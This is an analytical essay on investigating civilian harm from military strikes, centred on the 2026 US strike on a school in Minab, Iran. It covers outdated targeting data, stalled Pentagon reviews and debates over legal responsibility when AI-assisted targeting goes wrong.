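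Fighting made some visits impossible, and some investigators compensated by meeting witnesses elsewhere or asking local partners for photographs. Investigators who took no such steps rarely explained why, but commanders and lawyers accepted their conclusions anyway. The cases end in 2015, so the percentages do not describe current practice.

A site visit can uncover evidence that investigators would otherwise miss, as it did after a strike in Mosul in March 2017. An American bomb aimed at two snipers set off explosives that Islamic State had stored in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. Neither US nor Iraqi forces had known that people were sheltering there. A team of 12 spent several weeks on the case and had to visit the site to find the bodies on the lower floors, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* (2020).

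Site visits are rarely possible when a force bombs a country it does not control, as in Iran. Investigators then depend on satellite images, telephone interviews, hospital records and video from local people. AI can search and translate this material, but it also makes convincing fake videos easier to produce. Investigators should get the original video file where they can, match landmarks in the video to satellite images, and look for footage from a second source, filmed from another position.

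### Reporting the findings: the Kabul strike

The investigator reports to the commander who ordered the inquiry, and lawyers review the findings. The people who took part in the strike and any other command that uses the same software should also receive the findings. But personnel told McNerney and colleagues that they usually did not see the results of investigations into their own incidents.

Officials may also tell the public something different from what their analysts found. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine members of his family, including seven children. The strike team believed his white Toyota carried a bomb. There is no public evidence that AI proposed the target.

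Military documents that the New York Times obtained in 2023 show that analysts suspected civilian deaths within minutes of the strike, and within three hours had assessed that at least three children were dead. Officials still said that day that they had no indication of civilian casualties. They also cited a second explosion as evidence of a bomb, though the military later concluded that a propane tank had probably caused it. The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the Times published its own investigation.

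Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the case and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes). Video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but he thought this was easy to miss in real time. He recommended that someone on such teams be assigned to challenge the prevailing view. No one involved in the strike was disciplined.

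Said's review identified causes that investigators looking for one guilty person might have missed, and his recommendation would also help teams that are inclined to trust software. But most of the review stayed secret, so outsiders could not test his conclusion that the errors were reasonable. The initial assessment is more troubling, because the military had good evidence within three hours but took 19 days to acknowledge what it meant.

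### Correcting operations within hours

When a flaw may affect many targets, correction should begin as soon as there is a credible suspicion of a shared cause, without waiting for a full inquiry to finish or for proof that anyone was at fault.

Suppose that two hours after the warehouse strike, a local video shows the food distributor's sign. The duty officer asks which pending targets rely on a database entry that nobody has confirmed for five years. If each decision record lists its inputs, the officer can find those targets in minutes with a search. The search finds 120 among the 2,000 pending targets. The officer puts those on hold, recalls any aircraft already on the way to them and lets the other 1,880 proceed. If a fresh check takes 20 minutes, ten analysts can finish all 120 in four hours, starting with those scheduled soonest.

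The right step depends on the suspected flaw:

| Suspected flaw | Immediate step | Targets to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| A false database entry | Correct every copy | Those that relied on it |
| Entries unconfirmed for years | Stop using them as grounds for attack | Those with such an entry |
| A faulty model update | Return to the previous version | Those that only the new version nominated |
| A lowered score threshold | Restore the old threshold | Those that scored between the two |
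| A warning that reviewers routinely dismiss | Require a second person to clear it | Those where someone dismissed it |

Suspending a data source can remove protections, because the database that wrongly labels the warehouse may also correctly mark a hospital. It is safer to stop using the source to justify attacks but keep using it as a reason not to attack. Returning to an older model can also bring back errors that the update had fixed.

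The officer on duty needs authority to impose a hold without waiting for the commander. The commander could release an urgent target, such as an active missile launcher, from the hold but should have to record the reason. No armed force appears to have published such a procedure for AI targeting.

The same search can find past strikes that relied on the flaw, and investigators should examine those strikes together. McNerney and colleagues found that the US military usually treated each investigation as a separate event. After American aircraft bombed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, investigators did not compare the attack with earlier incidents, so they missed that many of its causes were familiar. By contrast, between 2009 and 2012, commanders in Afghanistan used periodic reviews of many incidents to change their tactics, and both the number and the rate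 of civilian casualties fell. McNerney and colleagues credit the reviews, although other changes in the war may have contributed.

### Israeli investigations since October 2023

Israel's General Staff has a standing fact-finding mechanism that examines incidents and passes its findings to the Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation.

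Action on Armed Violence, a British research group, counted 52 cases between October 2023 and June 2025 in which the army had said it was investigating or would investigate alleged harm or abuse by its forces. One had led to a prison sentence, for abusing detainees, and five had ended with findings of error or violation. Of the other 46 cases, 88 percent of the total, seven had closed without a finding of fault and 39 were unresolved or had no reported outcome.

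The army replied that it examines exceptional incidents and opens criminal investigations where it suspects an offence. In August 2024 it had reported 74 criminal investigations, 52 of them into the death or mistreatment of detainees. The figures give little sign that investigations of air strikes regularly reach a public result, though the British count covers only publicised cases and an unresolved case may still lead to charges. The figures also do not show how many of the strikes involved AI.

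The Israeli army can act quickly after a strike. Its drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers on 1 April 2024, and four days later it published findings, dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders. The victims included foreign citizens, whose governments were demanding answers and had much more influence than an unnamed family in Gaza has.

### The US civilian harm programme

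The Kabul and Baghuz strikes helped persuade the Pentagon to build a permanent system for this work. Its 2022 action plan contained 133 actions under 11 objectives, to be completed by September 2025. Commands hired specialists to map where civilians lived, challenge assumptions before strikes and assess harm afterwards. Just Security reports that the programme had more than 160 staff by the end of 2024. In 2017, CENTCOM had two full-time staff assessing harm from its strikes in Yemen, Syria and Iraq, according to The Intercept (2021).

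The programme had problems before the cuts. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that hiring was slow and that the steering committee did not name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024. The Joint Staff never set minimum standards for assessments, such as a list of questions to answer and sources to consult. A shared database of civilian harm was due in October 2025, but users who tested it found it unusable. The Pentagon had also rejected a recommendation from Congress's auditors to set measurable goals, so it is hard to show how many deaths the programme prevented.

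In February 2025, the Army's secretary and the Pentagon's acting policy chief proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the programme's main centre. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but commands had already reassigned staff and the Army had stopped funding the database. The inspector general found that none of the 11 objectives had been fully met. Staffing fell to about a tenth of its peak. Senators wrote in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) that the cuts had closed the civilian harm office at Joint Special Operations Command and removed specialists from the teams that develop targets. Officials told The Intercept that the centre's remaining staff were not allowed to investigate major incidents, including Minab.

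According to Defense One (2026), CENTCOM's leaders had argued against the cuts, writing that the work had "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal". The Army disagreed and supported ending the programme.

Two federal laws still apply. One requires a senior civilian official to develop a civilian casualty policy and oversee compliance with it. The policy must include uniform standards for investigating allegations and a way for the public to submit them. The other law requires the Pentagon to operate the centre and lists its duties. The Pentagon asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the second law. Elbridge Colby, its policy chief, maintains that the department complies with both laws because it has named the official and the centre has full-time staff. The DoD Inspector General replied that the laws also require the official and the centre to carry out their duties.

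The plan is also short of money. Just Security reports that the Pentagon had estimated it needed $72.8 million to meet the plan's requirements. Congress provided $11.6 million for 2026, and the department's request for 2027 appears to include no dedicated funding. Colby expected to finish a review of the policy by the end of December 2026. The Pentagon can rewrite the policy, but it cannot abolish the centre or do without a policy unless Congress changes the law.

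## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab as a test of review

The Pentagon had already cut most of its civilian-harm staff when the Iran war began. On the first morning, 28 February 2026, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. The strike was easier to review than many because the target could not move and, of the three countries fighting, only the United States is known to have Tomahawks.

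### The attack and the death toll

The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard navy compound, which Just Security describes as a lawful target. Teachers had heard that the war had started and were calling parents to collect their children. A UN fact-finding mission placed the attack between 10:30 and 11:30 a.m., according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). After one missile hit the school's lower floor, children went upstairs, and a second missile then hit that floor too. A surviving teacher recalled less than a minute between the two, according to Airwars (2026).

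Early death tolls came mainly from Iranian state media, and they differ. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives the state media figure as 168 people, most of them children, while CNN gives it as 168 children and 14 adults. In mid-March, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165 dead, and a Washington Post article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175.

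In April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the official death toll from 168 to 156. His list has 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Of the pupils, 73 were boys, although many news reports call the the site a girls' school. By October, Airwars had identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. The UN mission attributes at least 178 deaths to two American strikes, 22 of them at a sports centre in Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 for Minab. A total slightly above 150 is therefore much better supported than the early figures.

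ProPublica reports that President Trump told reporters on 7 March, without offering evidence, that Iran had struck the school. An Iranian video shows a Tomahawk hitting the naval base, but this does not by itself prove what hit the school. The UN mission counted seven detonation points across the base and the school, with direct hits on the centre of the school, and concluded that someone had chosen the building as an aim point. The US military's preliminary inquiry found American forces responsible, two officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

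### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, while images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance for the school, The New Arab reports. Recent images showed painted walls, play areas and sports fields, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*. The school had also been online for years, according to the headline of The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

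The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees the main US targeting database, still listed the building as military. CENTCOM used the agency's outdated intelligence to create the strike coordinates, according to a CNN report cited by Military Times. Sources differ on what the military thought the building was. Most describe it as part of the naval base. One person told the Washington Post that it was on the target list as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area but did not know whether officials had confused the two. An Iranian news agency's description of the school complex includes a workshop for furniture and household appliances, which might explain the word "factory", though no official has made that connection.

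An analyst's 2019 note that the site had changed never reached the targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, explains why such notes get lost. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

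Staff also reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine complained that they kept revalidating the building as a military target (Kaine, 2026). Each revalidation would have given the entry a more recent review date without adding a new observation.

Old photographs do not fully explain the mistake. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The fence had gone up by 2016, so even those images should have shown it. The fence was a good reason to ask whether the building still belonged to the base, though it did not prove that the building was a school. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, points out that reviewers who did not compare newer images with older ones would have had little reason to notice the change.

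Two further checks might have caught the error. According to Albergotti's sources, people normally look over planned targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for a software comparison of satellite images if something looks wrong. US doctrine also has an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts test the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Nobody has said publicly whether CENTCOM requested either check for the school.

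That left the automatic warnings about old data, which senior commanders reportedly bypassed in the rush to start the war. Harici, a Turkish outlet that relayed CNN's account of the warnings, reported that a target could join a strike list only with a senior officer's approval. CNN's sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not confirmed their account. If the sources are right, the system had flagged the school's data as old before the strike, and an officer with the authority to stop and check went ahead anyway.

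### What is known about AI's part

The Pentagon has not disclosed what part AI played, if any, in the decision to hit this building. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from a human error common in wartime. People suspected AI partly because the strike came, as Lawfare notes, days after a public quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of Maven.

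Former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that they blamed the analysts who had compiled target lists over many years. They considered the Minab compound a typical planned target, whereas the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving ones. The dates support their account. The New Arab reports that the compound entered the database well over ten years ago, before Project Maven existed. The Decoder repeats a claim that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but even if true, this does not show that Claude suggested this one. Software might still have ranked the target, summarised its file or matched it with a missile, and there is no public evidence either way.

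Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can share the blame even if it didn't create the bad intelligence. On this view, AI carried old errors into operations at unprecedented speed and scale, and left people fewer chances to verify targets. That fits the reported rush. But the argument depends on showing that people would have checked the school's file if operations had moved more slowly, and the file had gone uncorrected through years of peacetime reviews.

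Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because even an internet search could have revealed the school. Some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps. This would probably help, but commanders had reportedly bypassed automatic warnings already. An alert that a map labels the building a primary school would at least be harder to dismiss than an alert that its data is old.

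### How the review stalled

Within a week of the strike, analysts had completed the first two phases of battle damage assessment, which indicated that US forces had hit the school, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July. One of CNN's sources said that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. WFMD reported that in March Hegseth announced an investigation led by a general from outside CENTCOM. The general, whom the Pentagon has not named, submitted findings to CENTCOM in April.

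Little happened publicly after that. By early July, nobody had asked the DIA for the third phase, in which its analysts would normally study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources called this omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike. They also said CENTCOM had let investigators interview only a handful of officers.

A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, saying the independent investigation replaced the third phase because the case needed people with no connection to any agency that had a role in the strike. This is reasonable, since the DIA would have been examining a failure of its own data. The official added that the review was delayed after April because investigators needed to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of potential mistakes. One of Cohen's sources replied that both reviews could have run at the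 same time, with the DIA's work serving as evidence without deciding who was at fault. Investigators could have addressed the conflict of interest by having someone outside the agency check its work.

Cohen's sources suspected that leaders at the Pentagon and CENTCOM also wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025. That year, a third-phase DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. No public document confirms this motive.

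Neither explanation justifies withholding the lessons from commanders who were still choosing targets. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) reported the suspected cause on 11 March. By CENTCOM's counts, US forces struck roughly 7,500 more targets between that date and 6 April. CENTCOM may have rechecked other old entries in its targeting data, but it has not said so.

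Members of Congress tried to get the findings released. In June, senators put a clause in a draft defence bill that would withhold three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026). About two dozen Democratic senators then asked for an unclassified account of what had gone wrong and what the Pentagon was doing to prevent a repeat. Kaine's letter of 24 July asked how far the report's review had got and who still had to sign it. Citing the investigation, Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose. In July he said he doubted there could ever be a conclusive report, and suggested without evidence that pictures of American missile fragments might be AI-generated.

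On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would be withheld until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays the story, adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. If so, the further inquiries the US official described in July cannot explain the whole delay. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) claims to describe the findings, but Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster and its account needs independent confirmation. In early December, a month after the election and more than nine months after the strike, there was still no sign that the Pentagon had published the report.

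### The UN mission's finding of recklessness

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published its conclusions first, on 17 September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. An attack is indiscriminate in law if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, so the term can apply even though guided missiles hit the middle of one building.

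The mission found that commanders meant to hit the school building and were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", in a passage quoted by *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Geo News, 2026). It therefore considered the failure to update the database and confirm the target reckless, not just negligent. The mission did not conclude that commanders knew the building was a school, although a reader could infer this from *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), which summarises the finding as the United States intentionally targeting a school building.

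The physical part of this finding is well supported by satellite images, videos and munitions analysis. The mission also interviewed 73 people, though for a report that also covers Iran's repression of protesters. Its finding about what commanders were aware of is harder to assess, because YAC News lists no internal American records among the evidence. The best public evidence is CNN's account of the warnings, but "bypassed" could mean either that an officer opened the school's file, saw the alert and dismissed it, or that someone waived the alerts for a whole batch of targets without looking at any one of them. Dismissing the school's alert would show awareness of a risk at that building, while waiving a batch would show only awareness that some unknown share of the targets might be wrong.

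Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had made a more limited claim in March, that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The public evidence supports this claim more firmly, because the claim does not depend on what any officer was thinking. The building did not move, it had been on file for years, and requesting a current satellite image was an obvious step. The military could still rebut the claim by showing that someone made a serious check and got a misleading result.

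The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council, which had set up the mission, as a source of "unserious nonsense". The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the United States had left the council. The parts of these statements that the Associated Press quoted did not address the evidence about the database. The mission's report is not legally binding, but prosecutors could use it later.

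### What a decision record would have added

People in the government knew about several of the failures before the strike. The analyst had noted the change at the site, auditors had criticised the database, and the alerts had flagged the intelligence as old. More detailed record-keeping would not have saved the school unless it also required someone to act on those warnings. An automatic hold on any target with an unresolved alert might have saved it, if commanders could not lift the hold for hundreds of targets at once.

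A complete decision record would have been most useful afterwards, for the questions that public accounts leave open:

| Open question | What public accounts say | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the military believe the building was? | Part of a naval base, a factory or possibly an arms depot | A copy of the target file as it stood on 28 February |
| How recent was the evidence? | Imagery about seven years old, with several later reviews | The date of each image, separate from the date of each review |
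| Did anyone weigh the warning about this building? | Commanders bypassed alerts for "expediency" | The alert log, with the name, time and number of targets cleared together |
| Did analysts vet the target? | Unclear | The vetting request and result, or a note that nobody made one |
| Did AI affect the decision? | Officials consider it an unlikely cause | Logs of any software that proposed, ranked or described the target |

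The record could show only whether anyone had checked the false entry against the 2019 note, a new satellite image or the school's own website, and could not have corrected the entry itself.

Investigators may already have most of these answers. The general's team interviewed people who took part in the strike, and a system that issues alerts and requires a senior officer's approval probably keeps some log of both. Outsiders cannot tell whether the logs are complete. But the public does not know what the inquiry found in April because of a decision to withhold the findings, which better software would not have changed.

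Some details may deserve secrecy, such as a satellite's capabilities or the names of junior analysts. The Pentagon could still publish the age of the evidence, the rank of whoever cleared the warning, and the number of other targets on the first day's list that carried the same warning. Investigators could recheck five such targets in a day or two, but if there are 300, there may be other mistaken strikes among them that nobody has examined.

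## Assigning responsibility once the facts are known

Even with a complete account of the Minab strike, someone would still have to decide whether anyone deserves prosecution or discipline, and whether the United States owes the families compensation. Each decision has its own standard of proof, so a strike can break the law without anyone having committed a crime.

In an invented case, a commander orders each reviewer in a targeting cell to approve 100 targets an hour, which leaves 36 seconds for each. Software nominates a house as an enemy command post, with a score of 0.83. The previous day's drone image shows children in the yard, but a captain approves the target after 20 seconds without opening the image, and the bomb kills a family of six.

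The decision record shows that two days earlier the commander had lowered the score needed for a nomination from 0.90 to 0.80. In the developer's tests, 30 percent of nominations scoring between those two figures were wrong. The official who fielded the software sent the test report to the commander, who opened it, but did not send it to the reviewers. A legal adviser confirmed that an enemy command post is a lawful target but did not look at this house.

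### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a conviction generally requires intent and knowledge as the guilty state of mind (*mens rea*). People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events, which the court's judges have interpreted as virtual certainty. An honest mistake of fact is a defence if it means the person lacked the required state of mind. If the captain truly believed the house was a command post, they did not intend to attack civilians, even if the belief was careless.

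The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted a lower standard in the Galić case, holding that recklessness could make an attack on civilians wilful. A reckless attacker sees a risk that the people in the target area are civilians and goes ahead anyway. The tribunal did not treat it as enough that an attacker negligently failed to notice a risk that a careful person would have seen.

Even recklessness may be hard to prove when people rely on software. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that helping to cause an unlawful attack does not by itself make someone legally responsible, and that the mental element is especially hard to prove when a machine behaves unpredictably. The Asser Institute's summary of a 2021 article by the legal scholar Marta Bo reports that most cases in which people and machines select targets together would not meet even the lower standards,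 partly because the machine changes what people are aware of. The captain, for example, never saw the 30 percent error rate.

The Rome Statute also has no separate crime of failing to take precautions, so careless verification can violate Article 57 without being a war crime that the ICC can try. National military law is often broader. Several other people and bodies may also bear some responsibility.

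| Who | Possible responsibility | What someone must prove | Where to look in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | War crime, or dereliction of duty | Intent, knowledge or, in some courts, recklessness; for dereliction, neglect of a duty | Pages opened, warnings dismissed, messages |
| Commander | War crime, command responsibility or discipline | Knowledge of what the orders would cause, or failure to act on subordinates' crimes | Orders, threshold changes, reports the commander opened |
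| Legal adviser | Complicity, or professional discipline | Knowing help with an unlawful attack, or careless advice | The question, the facts supplied and the answer |
| Fielding official | Discipline or, in an extreme case, prosecution | Approval despite known dangers, or failure to pass on warnings | Test reports, version approvals |
| Developer | Civil liability, or complicity | A defect or concealed danger, or a knowing contribution to a crime | Version history, warnings to the customer |
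| State | Duty to make reparation | A violation of international law by its forces | The whole record, even if it identifies no guilty person |

### The person who approved the target

The 20-second approval is evidence of poor verification, but a prosecutor would also need to show what the captain was thinking. A message such as "don't open the images or we'll miss the quota" would help, because some legal systems treat deliberately avoiding the truth the same as knowing it. The case would be much stronger if the captain had opened the image, seen the children and approved the strike without further checks.

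Dereliction of duty is easier to prove. US military law punishes service members who neglect duties they knew or reasonably should have known about. If the cell's written procedure required reviewers to open recent imagery, the log would show that the captain did not follow it. The captain would reply that nobody could follow the procedure and meet the quota. Superior orders do not excuse a manifestly unlawful attack, but the captain was ordered to work quickly, not to bomb a family, and that order would at least reduce the captain's blame.

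The American attack on the Kunduz hospital killed 42 people. In 2016 the US military concluded that the attack was not a war crime because the people involved did not know they were striking a hospital. The military disciplined 16 of them, and none faced criminal charges.

Prosecution is even harder when an autonomous weapon selects the target. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) describes a hypothetical weapon that is programmed to attack tanks but attacks a bus full of civilians, while its operator fails to stop it. Any offence by the operator is an omission, and it may depend on whether the operator foresaw the danger and let the attack continue or never noticed it. The record would have to show what the operator's screen displayed and whether there was time to intervene.

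### The commander who set the pace

The commander knew the error rate for targets scoring between 0.80 and 0.90, and the captain did not. Suppose that 20 of the captain's 100 approvals each hour fall in that range. If 30 percent of those are wrong and the captain catches none, the captain approves about six wrong targets an hour. If the errors are independent, the chance of approving no wrong targets in an hour is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in 1,000. A captain who knew the error rate would have faced a 30 percent risk of error on this file, while the commander could be virtually certain that some bombs would hit the wrong buildings.

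A court might still refuse to treat this as intent to attack civilians. The defence would argue that every commander in a long campaign knows some strikes will go wrong, and that knowing an error rate is different from knowing that a particular house holds a family. Some of the buildings hit by mistake might also be empty. The prosecution could answer that this commander chose to add riskier targets and left reviewers almost no time to catch the errors. The prosecution's argument is stronger where recklessness is enough to convict, since the commander had read about the risk and accepted it.

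Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. This route seems easier because, under the Rome Statute, it can be enough that a military commander should have known about the crimes. According to Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, the prosecutor must also prove that the commander had effective control over the subordinate and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures. The captain is clearly a subordinate, but if the captain made an honest mistake and committed no crime, the commander cannot be liable in this way.

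In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) propose treating an autonomous system as a subordinate that a commander can direct, restrict or withdraw, much like a soldier. In their view, the machine need only carry out the physical part of a crime, such as an attack on civilians, for command responsibility to apply. They draw on the argument that a commander may be liable for failing to stop a soldier whom a court would excuse, for example because of diminished mental capacity.

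Spadaro replies that commanders direct, restrict and withdraw all their weapons, and nobody calls other weapons subordinates. Effective control includes the ability to punish crimes or refer them to the authorities, and a commander can do neither with software. Soldiers are also excused only in exceptional cases, whereas no machine can form criminal intent. Her reading that an AI system is not a subordinate fits the existing law better. Command responsibility would still apply if the captain had knowingly approved an attack on civilians and the commander had ignored reports of it.

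### Lawyers, officials and developers

The legal adviser gave a correct answer to a general question. Criminal complicity would require proof that the adviser knew about an unlawful attack and helped with it, and the record contains no evidence of this. But if the adviser had reviewed the order for 100 approvals an hour and raised no concern about verification, a professional inquiry could ask why.

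The official who fielded the software understood its weakness but told only the commander. Failing to tell the reviewers looks like grounds for discipline, because they needed the warning most. Criminal liability is more speculative. Gaeta (2024) suggests that an official involved in a weapons review might be criminally responsible for seriously failing to determine whether a new weapon is illegal. This depends on reading Article 36 as imposing duties on individuals as well as states.

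A developer who knowingly helps others commit war crimes can be an accomplice, but ordinary programming errors fall well short of that. Civil claims face other obstacles. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from certain claims over defective designs. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that only the contractor knew of. The developer in the invented case gave a warning, so it might well qualify. If it had hidden the test results, it would lose that protection and might face a fraud claim from the government.

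### The state

Under international law, a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare made states responsible for all acts by members of their forces and required a state that violated the convention's rules to pay compensation where appropriate. A failure to take precautions can be proved without showing a guilty state of mind.

The invented case probably meets this standard. The house could not move, nothing suggests that the strike was urgent, and the image of the children was one click away. The state therefore probably failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, even if no individual committed a crime. But governments traditionally bring such claims against each other, and a family has no general right under international law to bring its own. If the state had checked carefully and made a reasonable mistake, it would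 owe the family nothing under existing international law.

### The dispute over a responsibility gap

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) makes the best-known argument that autonomous weapons leave nobody fairly responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow starts from the principle that war can be just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. He argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had disclosed that the machine could attack the wrong targets, or if it had learned to make choices they could not predict. It would also be unfair to blame the commander, who sent the machine into battle but did not control its choice. The machine cannot be responsible either, because it does not suffer and so cannot be punished.

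Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but lack the moral understanding to bear full responsibility. He concludes that using these weapons is unethical, because it would be unfair to blame the commander and unfair to the dead to blame nobody. He also anticipated decision-support systems when he asked whether a pilot who relies on an AI to identify a target can still be responsible if the AI is wrong.

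His argument is much less convincing for current targeting software. People choose its data, set its thresholds and decide how much time reviewers get, and in the invented case at least one of them knew the error rate. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) likewise argues that AI continues a long trend of distancing people who use force from its consequences, but does not fundamentally change the moral structure that governs the use of force.

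The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) accepts that some deaths would go unpunished but denies that this is a special objection to autonomous weapons. He points out that a soldier who attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. In his view, a gap in accountability matters only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers". If machines eventually misidentify fewer targets, fewer deaths will go unpunished.

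*Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo's reply to Heller, argues that he compares humans with autonomous weapon systems (AWS) when the two no longer exist separately. People label the training data and set the rules, the software then shapes what other people see, and their errors compound one another. The captain's mistake may be what some researchers call a forced error, one that earlier decisions made inevitable. Bo also warns that courts may blame the person nearest the incident. Studies of aviation accidents found that responsibility stayed with pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. When she wrote, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime involving AI-enabled targeting.

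Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, accepts that people and machines often work together and calls automation bias a reasonable fear. But he insists that whether a combination of people and software harms fewer civilians is an empirical question, and that a state that wants to use an autonomous weapon must show that it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would. Bo had objected that no good statistics exist on human targeting errors, and Heller replies that psychology experiments and records of soldiers' shooting accuracy provide some evidence. This evidence has little bearing on staff who choose buildings from a screen, so it is a weak baseline for decision-support systems.

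Heller is right that the gap existed before AI. Nobody faced criminal charges for the attacks on the Belgrade embassy or the Kunduz hospital. A lowered threshold in targeting software can affect hundreds of targets, whereas an analyst's misjudgement may affect one. But software can also make responsibility easier to trace, because a log can show who lowered the threshold and what that person had read. Bo's concern therefore matters most when investigators look only at the final approval.

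### Software as a subordinate or an accomplice

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue that courts should close the accountability gap by adapting existing doctrines to decision-support systems. They would treat the software as a "digital subordinate" that commanders must test, monitor and correct. Commanders who should have known about its violations would be criminally liable. The duty to punish would apply to the people behind the software. Developers, procurement officers and operators could also count as commanders because they help determine which targets the software selects.

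They would also treat the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and prosecute people who knowingly contribute to its unlawful results as accessories. Their model is the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who helped supply weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. The judges convicted him for knowingly making a significant contribution to the group's crimes, not as a direct perpetrator.

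Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, which would allow punishment without proof of fault. They argue that serious international crimes carry moral blame, and that adopting strict liability would require a new treaty and an amendment to the Rome Statute when states are resisting new limits. Reopening the Geneva Conventions might even weaken them. Scharf and Bazzy also reject basing strict liability on joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine the Yugoslavia tribunal used to hold members of a group responsible for one another's foreseeable crimes. That doctrine still requires foreseeability. The ICC has never applied the doctrine's broadest form, and the tribunal for Cambodia refused to.

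Scharf and Bazzy's own proposal has a similar weakness. Katanga helped fighters he knew intended to commit crimes. The form of liability the court used requires a group with a common criminal purpose, and neither a targeting cell trying to find command posts nor its software has one. The Rome Statute also requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy. At one point Scharf and Bazzy would extend accessory liability to people who merely should have known that their contribution bypassed legal safeguards, which is close to punishing negligence. The duties they describe are sensible, but military regulations could impose them more securely than a creative reading of criminal law.

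### Paying for harm without proving a crime

In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof observes that an autonomous weapon could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, in which case nobody would be criminally liable. Under her proposal, the state that used the weapon would still have to pay for the harm as a tort, a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. Her 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, extends the idea to civilian harm in war more generally, including harm from lawful attacks.

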